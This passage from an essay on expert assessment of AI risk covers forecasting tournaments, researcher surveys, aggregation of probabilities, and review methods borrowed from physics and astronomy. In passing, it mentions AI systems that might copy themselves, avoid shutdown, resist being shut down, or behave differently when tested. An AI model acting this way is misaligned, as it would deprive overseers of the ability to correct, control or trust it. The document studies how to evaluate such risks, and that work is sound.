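Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, where the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Few people changed their minds during four months of argument, even though they were offered money for persuading others. Group pressure usually makes people converge, so the lack of movement suggests that each side had reasons the other could not overcome. Participants may also have felt little need to revise their estimates, because no one will collect a prize for being right about 2100.

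When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. Experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures, including scores on mathematics and general-knowledge tests, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology. A kilogram of hydrogen from renewable power cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median forecasts were $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters.

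Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The four AI measures are weak grounds for giving the experts more weight, because one wave of progress drove them all and they probably count for little more than one surprise. The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. This undermines Cooke's method for AI extinction. If good and bad short-term forecasters hold the same spread of views on extinction, weighting people by their scores does not change the disagreement.

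The scoring gave better support to pooling, as the median forecast beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation. Individuals did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The pooled forecasts probably beat the first rule but not the second. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and experts at 9%.

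### Surveys of researchers

Tournaments take months, which limits how many people can take part. AI Impacts, a research group, instead sent a questionnaire to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, about one in seven of those contacted. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This is reassuring about characteristics such as age or country, but it is harder to find out how interested the non-respondents were in AI risk.

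Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Simply counting optimists and pessimists would therefore hide that many respondents were both hopeful and worried.

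The answers on timing depend even more on the question. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than respondents had said a year earlier. For the full automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same achievement, they gave 2116, 69 years later. Part of the difference may come from people imagining actual jobs in the second case. The survey also asked timing questions in two forms (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Some people were asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. The second form tends to produce later dates.

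Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that to pool the answers, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, surveys like these may also draw too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

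Critics object most to the extinction question. AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half said 5% or more. The complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The survey's leader replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underrated the method, perhaps because early write-ups described it too briefly.

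A team at University College London avoided the problem by asking an open-ended question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and coded the replies by hand. They believe it is the largest such study. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises the answer as no. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance when asked and still worry mostly about misinformation. Neither question measures what the researcher wants done. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

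Some of AI Impacts' forecasts can now be checked too, and like the tournament's, they underestimated AI progress. In December 2024 the median respondent among more than 1,000 researchers expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

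### The monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people repeatedly to track how their opinions change. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in 2025 and will run for three years. The experts are computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, and the panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public for comparison.

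The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts on its LEAP panel gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would pick that scenario as the best description of 2030. Someone who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect a quarter of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario, so the 23% is not a probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*. It has a good reason to ask such questions, because nobody can score a vague scenario directly, but the answers are easy to misread.

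The ninth wave of questions, on risk, went out between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate forecasts for two worlds. In the slow world, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid world, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined, as it was in 2022, by a 10% death toll.

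| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI specialists of 2022 put the risk at 12% by 2100 without assuming rapid progress, so the newer panel seems less worried, even though AI has advanced faster than almost anyone expected. The most likely reason is that the tournament recruited people who study existential risk, while the newer panel includes economists and others who don't.

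Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress adds risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed 10% of humanity. The same question of how society would respond divides LeCun and Yampolskiy. The likelihood of smaller disasters was less contentious. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

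Both groups of forecasters also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because the question covered only first releases, and Anthropic had already released both models. Without that rule, two forecasters could each claim to have been right about the same event.

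The Forecasting Research Institute's tenth and latest wave dealt with benefits. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the forecasts for a world of rapid progress include a ten-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot yet eradicate. Most of the panel's forecasts about AI capability have turned out too low. Todd, a member, expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 32% by the end of 2026, more than most members expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But the panel was right that AI would not yet have large effects on growth and employment.

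### Ten experts and three averages

All of these studies report medians, and a median can mislead badly when experts fall into two camps. Suppose ten experts privately estimate the chance that humanity loses control of AI this century, and six say 1% while four say 40%. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine their estimates into one number.

- The median is the middle answer. With the ten in order, the fifth and sixth are both 1%, so the median is 1%.
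- The mean is (6 × 1% + 4 × 40%) / 10, which comes to 16.6%.
- The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). A chance of 1% becomes 1/99, or 0.0101, and 40% becomes 40/60, or 0.667. The geometric mean of the ten is (0.0101⁶ × 0.667⁴)^(1/10), or 0.054. Converted back, 0.054 / 1.054 is 5.1%.

The median ignores extreme answers, which helps if some experts are careless. The mean suits someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants the overall chance. The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the experts hold separate evidence, and it has done well in some tests on forecasting questions with known outcomes. But from the same expert answers, the largest result here is more than sixteen times the smallest.

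The three also react differently to small changes in the panel.

| | Six at 1%, four at 40% | Five at 1%, five at 40% | Six at 0.01%, four at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 20.5% | 0.01% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.1% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 16.6% | 20.5% | 16.0% |

Replacing one sceptic with one worried expert multiplies the median by twenty, so a government could cause that change by switching its nominee, even if no expert's opinion changed. The geometric mean is instead sensitive to exactly how low the sceptics' estimates are. It falls to 0.3% if they say 0.01% rather than 1%, although few people can tell those two probabilities apart by introspection.

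No average can fix this, because a single number can't show that there are two camps with nobody in between. None of the ten gave an estimate of 16.6%, just as neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy gave the midpoint between theirs. The panel should publish all ten answers, anonymously if necessary, and give an average only alongside them, with the method stated.

Real surveys show splits like this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, 46% expected that only a few actors would still be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens would. Few were in between. The Council suggests that one camp expects ever-larger models to keep paying off, which would keep development expensive, and the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in forecasts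 on the institute's panel comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts, and a median shows neither.

A published distribution may not reach readers who see only a summary. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of its February wave, on when AI would beat a test of forecasting skill, gave a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers could check its complaint only because the institute had published the full report.

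### Finding out what the dispute turns on

A distribution of judgements shows where the camps are but not why they disagree. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to explain one such split through an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

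The participants read each other's arguments and then searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the two sides expected the answer to this question to narrow the gap between them by about one percentage point out of twenty.

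This number is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a few more years of testing will settle the matter. The two sides were much closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which included very low well-being as well as mass death. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm might come and where the burden of proof lies. Sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard, so they wanted strong evidence for an exception. The worried group thought that building something more capable than people was obviously dangerous, so they wanted strong evidence that it was safe. Both positions rest on general assumptions that a test result before 2030 would not change very much.

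In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly more capable than humans within a few years. That month Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen published a statement of common ground with Narayanan and Kapoor in the magazine *Asterisk*.

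The two sides agreed on more than their readers might have guessed, including that nobody has yet solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need more capacity to follow what the companies are doing. They also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that it would not if strong AGI came soon. Their main remaining disagreements were about whether it will come soon and whether progress will speed up sharply once AI can do AI research. Their joint statement was negotiated and gave no probabilities, so it doesn't show how much either side changed its views.

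Events since then partly support each side. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in "AI 2027". The scenario put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was already earning about $65 billion. The large effects on growth and employment have not appeared, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A panel that wrote down the two conditionals could say which observations would favour which view, which would help a minister more than an average of the two views.

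### Are the numbers worth having?

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on past frequencies, as insurers do, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so an estimate rests on an expert's personal judgement, and writing it as "3%" makes it look like a measurement. They added that a record of good forecasts on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, because nobody can observe enough rare events to score such estimates.

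The tournament results are a reason to doubt precise long-term estimates of AI risk, because forecasters' short-term accuracy did not indicate who was right about extinction. Forecasters who were wrong by years about AI progress in mathematics are also unlikely to be precise about 2100. Progress was faster than they expected, but this doesn't show that their risk estimates are too low, because faster progress raises the risk only if the arguments about control are right.

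The reply is that governments have to act on some judgement anyway. A minister who does nothing because the probabilities are unreliable has acted as if the risk were small. If experts use only words, one can write "a real possibility" to mean 1% and another to mean 40%, and neither will notice the disagreement. Numbers at least make it visible. Pooled forecasts also do well where people can check them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Those forecasts looked hours to years ahead, not as far as 2100.

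This reply justifies collecting and publishing all the numbers, but not multiplying a 3% chance of extinction by eight billion lives to decide what a safety test is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to object to that use. A panel can reasonably rely on forecasts for questions that will be settled within a few years, and treat long-term forecasts as a record of who believes what.

To help the minister decide whether to require safety tests, the panel could ask each expert for two private forecasts of the risk, one assuming that she requires the tests and one assuming that she doesn't. Neither forecast would be well grounded. But if the six sceptics and the four worried experts all thought that tests would halve the risk, she would learn that they agree about the effect of testing even though they disagree about the size of the risk. If only the four worried experts thought so, she would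 know to ask next why the two groups disagree about the effect of testing.

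## Turning many analyses into one claim: what physics collaborations do

A panel that has collected its members' private judgements still has to publish one text in all their names. The physics collaborations ATLAS and CMS each do this roughly a hundred times a year, and each paper makes a claim on behalf of about three thousand people, most of whom had no part in the analysis. To make those claims trustworthy, they rely on a long internal review and several methods that stop physicists from fooling themselves. An assessment of AI risk could copy some of these methods, but others work only because physicists can count collisions.

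### From working group to journal

*A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes how an idea at ATLAS, such as that a new particle might show up as an excess of photon pairs, becomes a published paper. The work starts in one of the collaboration's working groups. The physicists form an analysis team and state the paper's goals, and an Editorial Board of colleagues reviews the work. The proposal needs approval before anyone starts drafting.

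The team then writes a short paper for the journal and a much longer analysis note that explains every step to its colleagues. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), which describes a panel of AI reviewers modelled on a collaboration's internal review, gives a target of 50 to 100 pages for a complete note. The Editorial Board decides whether the analysis is worth publishing. If it is, the draft goes to the whole collaboration for comments, which are discussed at an approval meeting. The team revises the paper and circulates it again, and the editing ends with a closure meeting. The chair of the Publication Committee signs off on the paper, followed by the Spokesperson, who heads the collaboration and is responsible for the quality of its results. The journal's referees see the paper only after both have signed off.

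*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2020) describes a similar process at CDF, a Fermilab experiment that helped discover the top quark. A CDF team had to present its result to its working group twice. After the first talk the group asked questions, some of which took substantial new work to answer, and the team could show the result to outsiders only once the group was satisfied with the answers. The draft paper then circulated within the collaboration until members reached consensus, which could take months or years. Consensus here means that nobody is still pressing an objection. It can't mean that everyone has checked the work, because at the LHC experiments not every member reads every paper. The rare member who still objects can leave the author list.

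The LHC experiments give every institute a quota of papers to read and comment on, so that someone reads each paper. An AI panel could copy this rule with almost no extra work. On the UN Panel, it would have guaranteed each chapter a few careful readers from other fields.

If a reviewer at ATLAS doubts a number, the team can run the analysis again on the same data. New doctoral students often begin by reproducing their predecessor's result. A reviewer of an AI panel's report who doubts that safeguards are falling behind capabilities has nothing comparable to rerun, because the claim rests on someone's reading of many unlike studies. The nearest substitute is a version of the analysis note. For each main claim, the writers could list the studies they used, the studies they set aside and their reasoning from the evidence to the claim, so that a sceptic could find the step to dispute.

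Researchers disagree about how much these collaborations run on authority. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues, 2023) places ATLAS and CMS towards the top-down end of scientific organisation. It says that such groups put consensus ahead of diversity of opinion and deal with dissent internally before they publish. *Designing for Reproducibility* (Feger, Dallmeier-Tiessen and colleagues, 2019), an interview study of physicists at CERN, reports a spokesperson's remark that nobody can fire a collaborator for refusing a task, because universities employ most collaborators. Both descriptions can be right, because the leaders control what goes out under the collaboration's name but have to persuade people to do the work.

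The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent years watching physicists at CERN for *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). She found that they treated the collaboration, more than any individual, as the one who knows a result. They also spent a great deal of time on what she called negative knowledge, meaning knowledge of their detector's limits and of everything that could imitate a signal. AI assessments could include more of this knowledge; for example, a chapter on loss of control might give as much space to how laboratory tests can mislead as to what they found.

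Galison and colleagues warn that enforced consensus can create a false appearance of agreement. Physicists can tolerate this because more data will usually expose mistakes that dissenters were too polite to challenge. For the gravest AI risks, such data may not arrive in time, so an AI panel that copies the collaborations' internal review should make its disagreements public.

### How the argument ends

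In *How Experiments End* (1987), the historian Peter Galison studied the 1973 discovery of neutral currents, a form of the weak nuclear force, and found that members of the experiments became convinced at different times and by different evidence. One of the last sceptics at Fermilab, David Cline, wrote to his colleagues that he could not see how to make the effect go away. The group could publish one claim even though its members believed it for different reasons.

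The philosopher Kent Staley describes a messier case in *The Evidence for the Top Quark* (2004). By 1994 CDF had a small excess of collisions that looked like top quarks, and the chance of background processes producing so many was about 1 in 400. Members argued at length about whether this amounted to a discovery. Some also worried that colleagues had chosen the rules for selecting collisions after seeing which ones made the excess larger. The collaboration published a long paper that claimed only "evidence". A year later, with more data, the chance of background processes producing the excess was one in a million for CDF and two in a million for its rival D0, according to *Signal Significance in Particle Physics*, and both announced that they had observed the top quark.

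The worry about selection rules applies directly to AI, because writers who expect a particular conclusion can choose, in good faith, the studies and definitions that support it.

### Fixing the method first

Physicists address this worry with blind analysis, in which they fix the method before anyone sees the result. The simplest way is to develop the whole analysis on simulated data and use the real data only when every choice is final. Often the team may also check its understanding of the background on real collisions that can't contain the signal. In precision measurements, software can add a secret number to the answer, so that nobody knows whether a correction moves the result towards the expected value or away from it. The collaboration has to agree beforehand to accept whatever comes out.

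Junk and Lyons give an example of the difference it can make to hide a result until the analysis decisions are made. In 1981 physicists at Stanford reported that 14 of 39 measurements on small niobium balls showed a fraction of an electron's charge. That suggested free quarks, which nobody else had convincingly found. The physicists had been deciding which runs to keep and which corrections to apply while they could see the resulting charge. Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate, suggested that the computer add a random number to each charge and subtract it only after they had made those decisions. The experiment published no further results.

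Writers of an AI assessment can't be blind in this sense, because they have already read the famous studies, but they can fix their rules in advance. Suppose they have to judge whether AI systems resist being shut down. Before searching the literature, they could agree which tests count (say, only those whose testers published the instructions they gave the model), how many separate groups must find the behaviour before they call it established, and what they will write if the groups disagree. The best time to negotiate these rules is before either the sceptics or the worried experts know which side the rules will favour.

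A coordinator could go further and remove the results and the developers' names from each study, then ask members to grade the methods. Some journals already review a study's methods before the results exist. Specialists would recognise many of the studies, so the blinding would be only partial.

Rules written in advance can also turn out to be bad, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI. Physicists can address this by tuning an analysis on a small part of the data, provided that they then freeze the analysis and leave that part out of the final result. An annual report could similarly draft its rules using last year's studies and apply them to this year's.

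Large collaborations also have dedicated groups calibrate the detector for everyone, so a team that hopes to find a new particle can't nudge the calibration in its favour, even unconsciously. In an AI assessment, one small group could settle the definitions and capability measurements that all the chapters use. That would make it harder for writers to pick convenient numbers, but a single bad number would do more damage.

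### Why five sigma

Physicists express the strength of a result in sigmas, or standard deviations, which measure how far it lies from what chance alone would usually produce. By convention, they call a three-sigma result "evidence" and require five sigma for a "discovery". Five sigma means that if there were no new particle, random fluctuations would produce a signal at least this strong about once in 3.5 million tries. As *Higgs in a box* (2022) points out, that figure is not the probability that the particle doesn't exist.

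The strict threshold makes sense given how many places physicists look. The chance of a three-sigma fluke in a single search is about 0.00135, or 1 in 740. In 100 independent searches, the chance of at least one such fluke is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

| Independent searches | Chance of at least one three-sigma fluke | Chance of at least one five-sigma fluke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 3.5 million |
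| 100 | 13% | 1 in 35,000 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 1 in 3,500 |

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace the threshold to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld of claimed new particles, many of which later experiments had failed to confirm. Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance would produce more than a hundred three-sigma bumps and several four-sigma ones every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. He also wrote that "a little enthusiasm" could easily make a two-sigma fluke look like a four-sigma one.

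Another physicist of that period, G. Lynch, wrote a program that hid a team's real graph among a hundred fakes, which the computer generated from a smooth curve with no particle in it. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the fakes as significant and dismissed the rest, along with his own real graph.

Physicists can now calculate part of the look-elsewhere effect, the increased chance of finding a fluke when searching in many places. When ATLAS announced the Higgs boson in 2012, its signal had a strength of 5.9 sigma at the mass where it appeared. Correcting for all the masses at which a bump might have turned up reduced this to 5.1 sigma. The correction raised the estimated probability of a fluke about a hundredfold, but the result stayed above the five-sigma threshold.

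A faulty instrument can produce a false result that passes the five-sigma standard. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported at about six sigma that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and the main cause was a badly connected optical cable. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, notes that if physicists have underestimated the dominant errors in their equipment by a factor of two, a five-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma one, and a fluke is 20,000 times more likely than they thought. He would prefer standards that vary with the claim, and suggests about three sigma for a process that established theory already predicts, seven for a whole new family of particles and more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos.

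An AI assessment can't adopt this kind of threshold for loss of control. Applying one requires a model that accurately predicts how often chance would produce a similar result if the effect were absent. Physicists have such a model because they understand ordinary collisions very well and can record billions of them. Nobody can say how often the laboratory results that now worry people would occur if there were no real danger of losing control of AI.

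Even if someone could do the calculation, five sigma would be the wrong standard. Physicists set it so high because a false discovery wastes years of work and embarrasses thousands of people, while a delay does little harm, since a new particle will still be there next year. Junk and Lyons contrast this with drug trials, where patients suffer while researchers wait for more data. Governments deciding about AI face the evidence dilemma and may not have time to wait.

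Physicists accept a much weaker standard, 95% confidence, for ruling out a particle at a given mass, because a mistaken exclusion does little harm. For AI hazards, wrongly ruling out a danger may be worse than a false alarm. Testers can still use the physicists' method on AI. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, they can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time, because a model with a 1% rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a rate well below 1% could still be dangerous if customers will run the model a billion times, and the limit doesn't apply to real use if the model behaves differently when tested.

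Lyons's argument for varying the standard uses Bayes' theorem, which is more useful to an AI panel than the threshold. Under the theorem, the odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a laboratory result is 20 times more likely when loss of control is a real danger than when it isn't, an expert who started at 50% should move to about 95%, and one who started at 0.1% should move to about 2%. They would still disagree widely, even though both reasoned correctly.

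A panel could therefore ask its members how strongly each piece of evidence favours one view over the other, separately from asking what they conclude. Members who disagree about the conclusion might agree about the factor of 20. Often they won't, because experts with different models of the world also disagree about what each model predicts. The panel can then report that more specific disagreement.

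### Two experiments

Feger and colleagues note that the LHC collaborations mostly work separately so that they can verify each other's findings, and that ATLAS and CMS compete because their goals are so similar. Each collaboration usually keeps its unpublished results confidential and has its own statistics committee, partly because physicists suspect that rivals would give them over-cautious advice. When ATLAS and CMS both announced the Higgs boson, at about the same mass and each at about five sigma, their agreement was convincing because neither team could have influenced the other's result.

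Agreement between experiments is weaker evidence when they share a mistake. In 2003 four experiments reported a particle made of five quarks, at four to five sigma, and over the next couple of years six more found evidence for it. Other experiments, many with much more data, found nothing, and one repeated an earlier positive experiment with far more collisions and failed to confirm the result. Physicists concluded that the particle did not exist. Junk and Lyons suggest that the positive experiments may have misjudged the background and selected their data without blinding. Later experimenters also knew where earlier ones had seen the signal. Anyone counting AI assessments that agree should be careful for the same reason.

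The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel share a chair and sources, so they are much less separate than those ten experiments were. Governments could commission another assessment from writers who have worked on neither, and ask them to finish before reading the others' drafts. The small number of specialists makes this difficult, but the new team could cover one contested chapter instead of a whole report.

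### A planted signal

The LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which look for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions), have tested their whole procedure with a fake signal. A few members had permission to move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave without telling their colleagues. On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a strong signal, which members nicknamed the Big Dog. The collaborations spent about six months checking it, estimated that noise would imitate such a signal no more than once in 7,000 years, and drafted a paper. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope at a meeting in California and learned that the signal had been planted.

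Harry Collins, a sociologist who had followed the field for decades, describes those months in *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* (2013). One dispute was about how to estimate the noise. Analysts shift one detector's data in time against the other's and count how many matches turn up by chance. Some of these matches paired the Big Dog in one detector with ordinary noise in the other. Keeping them made the noise look worse and the signal weaker, but removing them meant assuming the signal was real in order to show that it was. Competent people with identical data disagreed, and the planted signal let them have the argument before a real discovery depended on it.

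The exercise was limited because members knew that a signal might be planted, which may have affected how hard they worked and how much they dared to claim. But it showed that the group could recognise a strong signal, and it gave members practice before a real one arrived in September 2015. The group had not been confident enough to claim a detection from a weaker signal planted in 2007.

A panel could plant errors in its own draft to test its reviewers. Nobody can plant a fake loss of control, and a fake paper in the public literature would mislead people outside the exercise. Suppose the organisers alter ten figures or citations, and reviewers find seven of them along with 35 genuine mistakes. If genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have caught 70% of them, so the draft had about 50 and about 15 remain. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate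 how many bugs are left in a program. The organisers would have to warn members that errors might be planted, keep a list of them and remove every one before publication, since a single forgotten error would do more harm than the exercise was worth. The method finds factual errors but does not measure whether the panel has described a disagreement fairly.

### Four teams that could not talk

The most useful method for an AI panel comes from astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world, and in 2019 it produced the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87. The data came from eight telescopes at only six locations, which left large gaps. Infinitely many images would fit the data, so the astronomers had to add assumptions about what a plausible image looks like. Those assumptions could easily have biased the image toward what they hoped to see.

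*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how the collaboration split into four teams, which for seven weeks could not discuss their images, or even the quality of the data, with one another. Each team chose its own methods. Two mainly used CLEAN, a long-established technique that builds an image out of bright points, and two used newer methods that search for the image that best fits both the data and a set of stated assumptions. When the teams compared their images, all four showed a ring of about the same size, brighter in the south. The ring's thickness and the way its brightness varied around it differed substantially between images.

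In a later stage, the astronomers tested the methods on artificial data with known answers. They simulated observations of four simple shapes, including a filled disk and a pair of separate blobs, and chose settings that reproduced all of them well. A method that turned a disk into a ring would have failed. They then averaged images from three methods into the picture the public saw.

In *Coloring Black Holes*, Ochigame, Skulberg and van Dongen (2026) tried other settings in the telescope's software and concluded that many different images were plausible. They consider the limited variation between these images better evidence than the famous averaged image, much as a panel's full set of estimates is more informative than their mean.

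The teams were less independent than their seven weeks without contact suggest. According to *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), trained astronomers could see signs of a ring in the measurements before anyone made an image, and theorists had predicted one. Isolation stopped the teams from influencing each other, but they all already expected a ring. Galison and colleagues add that agreement between methods proves little if all of them rely on the same mistaken assumption. They also report that, in computer models of scientific communities, groups whose members communicate less are more likely to reach the truth but take longer.

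An AI assessment could closely copy the four-team method. Three teams of three, drawn from a group like Bengio's writers, could each take a few weeks to draft the passage on loss of control, working from the same question and without contact with the other teams. The chair should pick teams that differ, as the two kinds of imaging method did, with one led by a sceptic and another by someone who expects catastrophe. Claims that appear in all three drafts would be the equivalent of the ring, while those in only one would need a closer look before they entered the report as settled.

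The organisers should then not discard a finding just because only some teams reached it. Galison and colleagues point out that the telescope's astronomers, by insisting on features that every method found, may have missed real ones that only some methods could detect. The astronomers accepted this risk because a false ring would have been a disaster. Missing something is a greater concern for a report on AI risk. If one of three teams describes a way of losing control that the other two did not, it may be mistaken or may have noticed something they missed, so readers should see the idea with a note that only one team raised it.

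The astronomers changed the procedure for their second target, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which was harder to image. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that five teams worked separately, but as the deadline approached they were not comfortable submitting a single image each. The organisers let every team submit three. Teams drafting assessments of AI risk should also be allowed to submit more than one account of a contested question, because a team that has to choose one will sound more certain than it is.

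### A trap in voting claim by claim

Galison and colleagues ask whether a collaboration should agree on individual statements or on whole sets of connected ones, a question that also arises when a group merges separate drafts. Physicists mostly agree on whole sets, approving or rejecting a complete paper with its argument and conclusion together. A panel that instead goes through a long report sentence by sentence can end up with a text that contradicts itself, even though each member's views are consistent.

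Suppose that three experts must consider two premises.

- P: within ten years, developers will build AI systems that can carry out long plans without human help.
- Q: developers will have no reliable way to notice when such systems pursue goals that nobody intended.

All three agree that there is a serious risk of loss of control if both premises are true, and not otherwise.

| | P | Q | P and Q, so serious risk |
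|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel takes a majority vote on each sentence, it will report that the capable systems are coming, that nobody will be able to notice when they go wrong, and that there is no serious risk. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting rule that counts all experts equally and treats every statement the same way can guarantee a consistent, complete set of collective judgements, whatever consistent opinions the experts hold.

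The problem persists in long arguments even when larger majorities are required. If ten experts assess an argument with ten premises and each rejects a different one, every premise has the support of 90% of the panel, which most people would call broad agreement, yet nobody accepts the whole argument. The UN Panel's statement that no member need endorse every point is compatible with this situation.

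Using probabilities reduces the dilemma but does not remove it. Suppose A gives both premises 90%, B gives P 90% and Q 10%, C gives P 10% and Q 90%, and each expert thinks the premises are independent. Each premise averages about 63%, and multiplying the two averages gives 40% for the serious risk. But the experts' own probabilities for the risk are 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. The panel should therefore ask each expert for the probability of the conclusion as well as of the premises, and never calculate the conclusion's probability from the average for each premise.

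A panel can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, but here it would announce a serious risk that two of its three members deny. It can also vote only on the conclusion, which is consistent but leaves out the reasons. Neither method properly informs the minister deciding whether to require safety tests, who needs to know that B and C are both unworried but for incompatible reasons. B relies on developers' ability to notice misbehaviour, which tests could check now. C thinks the dangerous systems are more than ten years away, and would have to reconsider if they arrived early. Printing the whole table in the report would give her this information and show her which adviser to consult when something changes.

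## Wording uncertainty so that readers understand it

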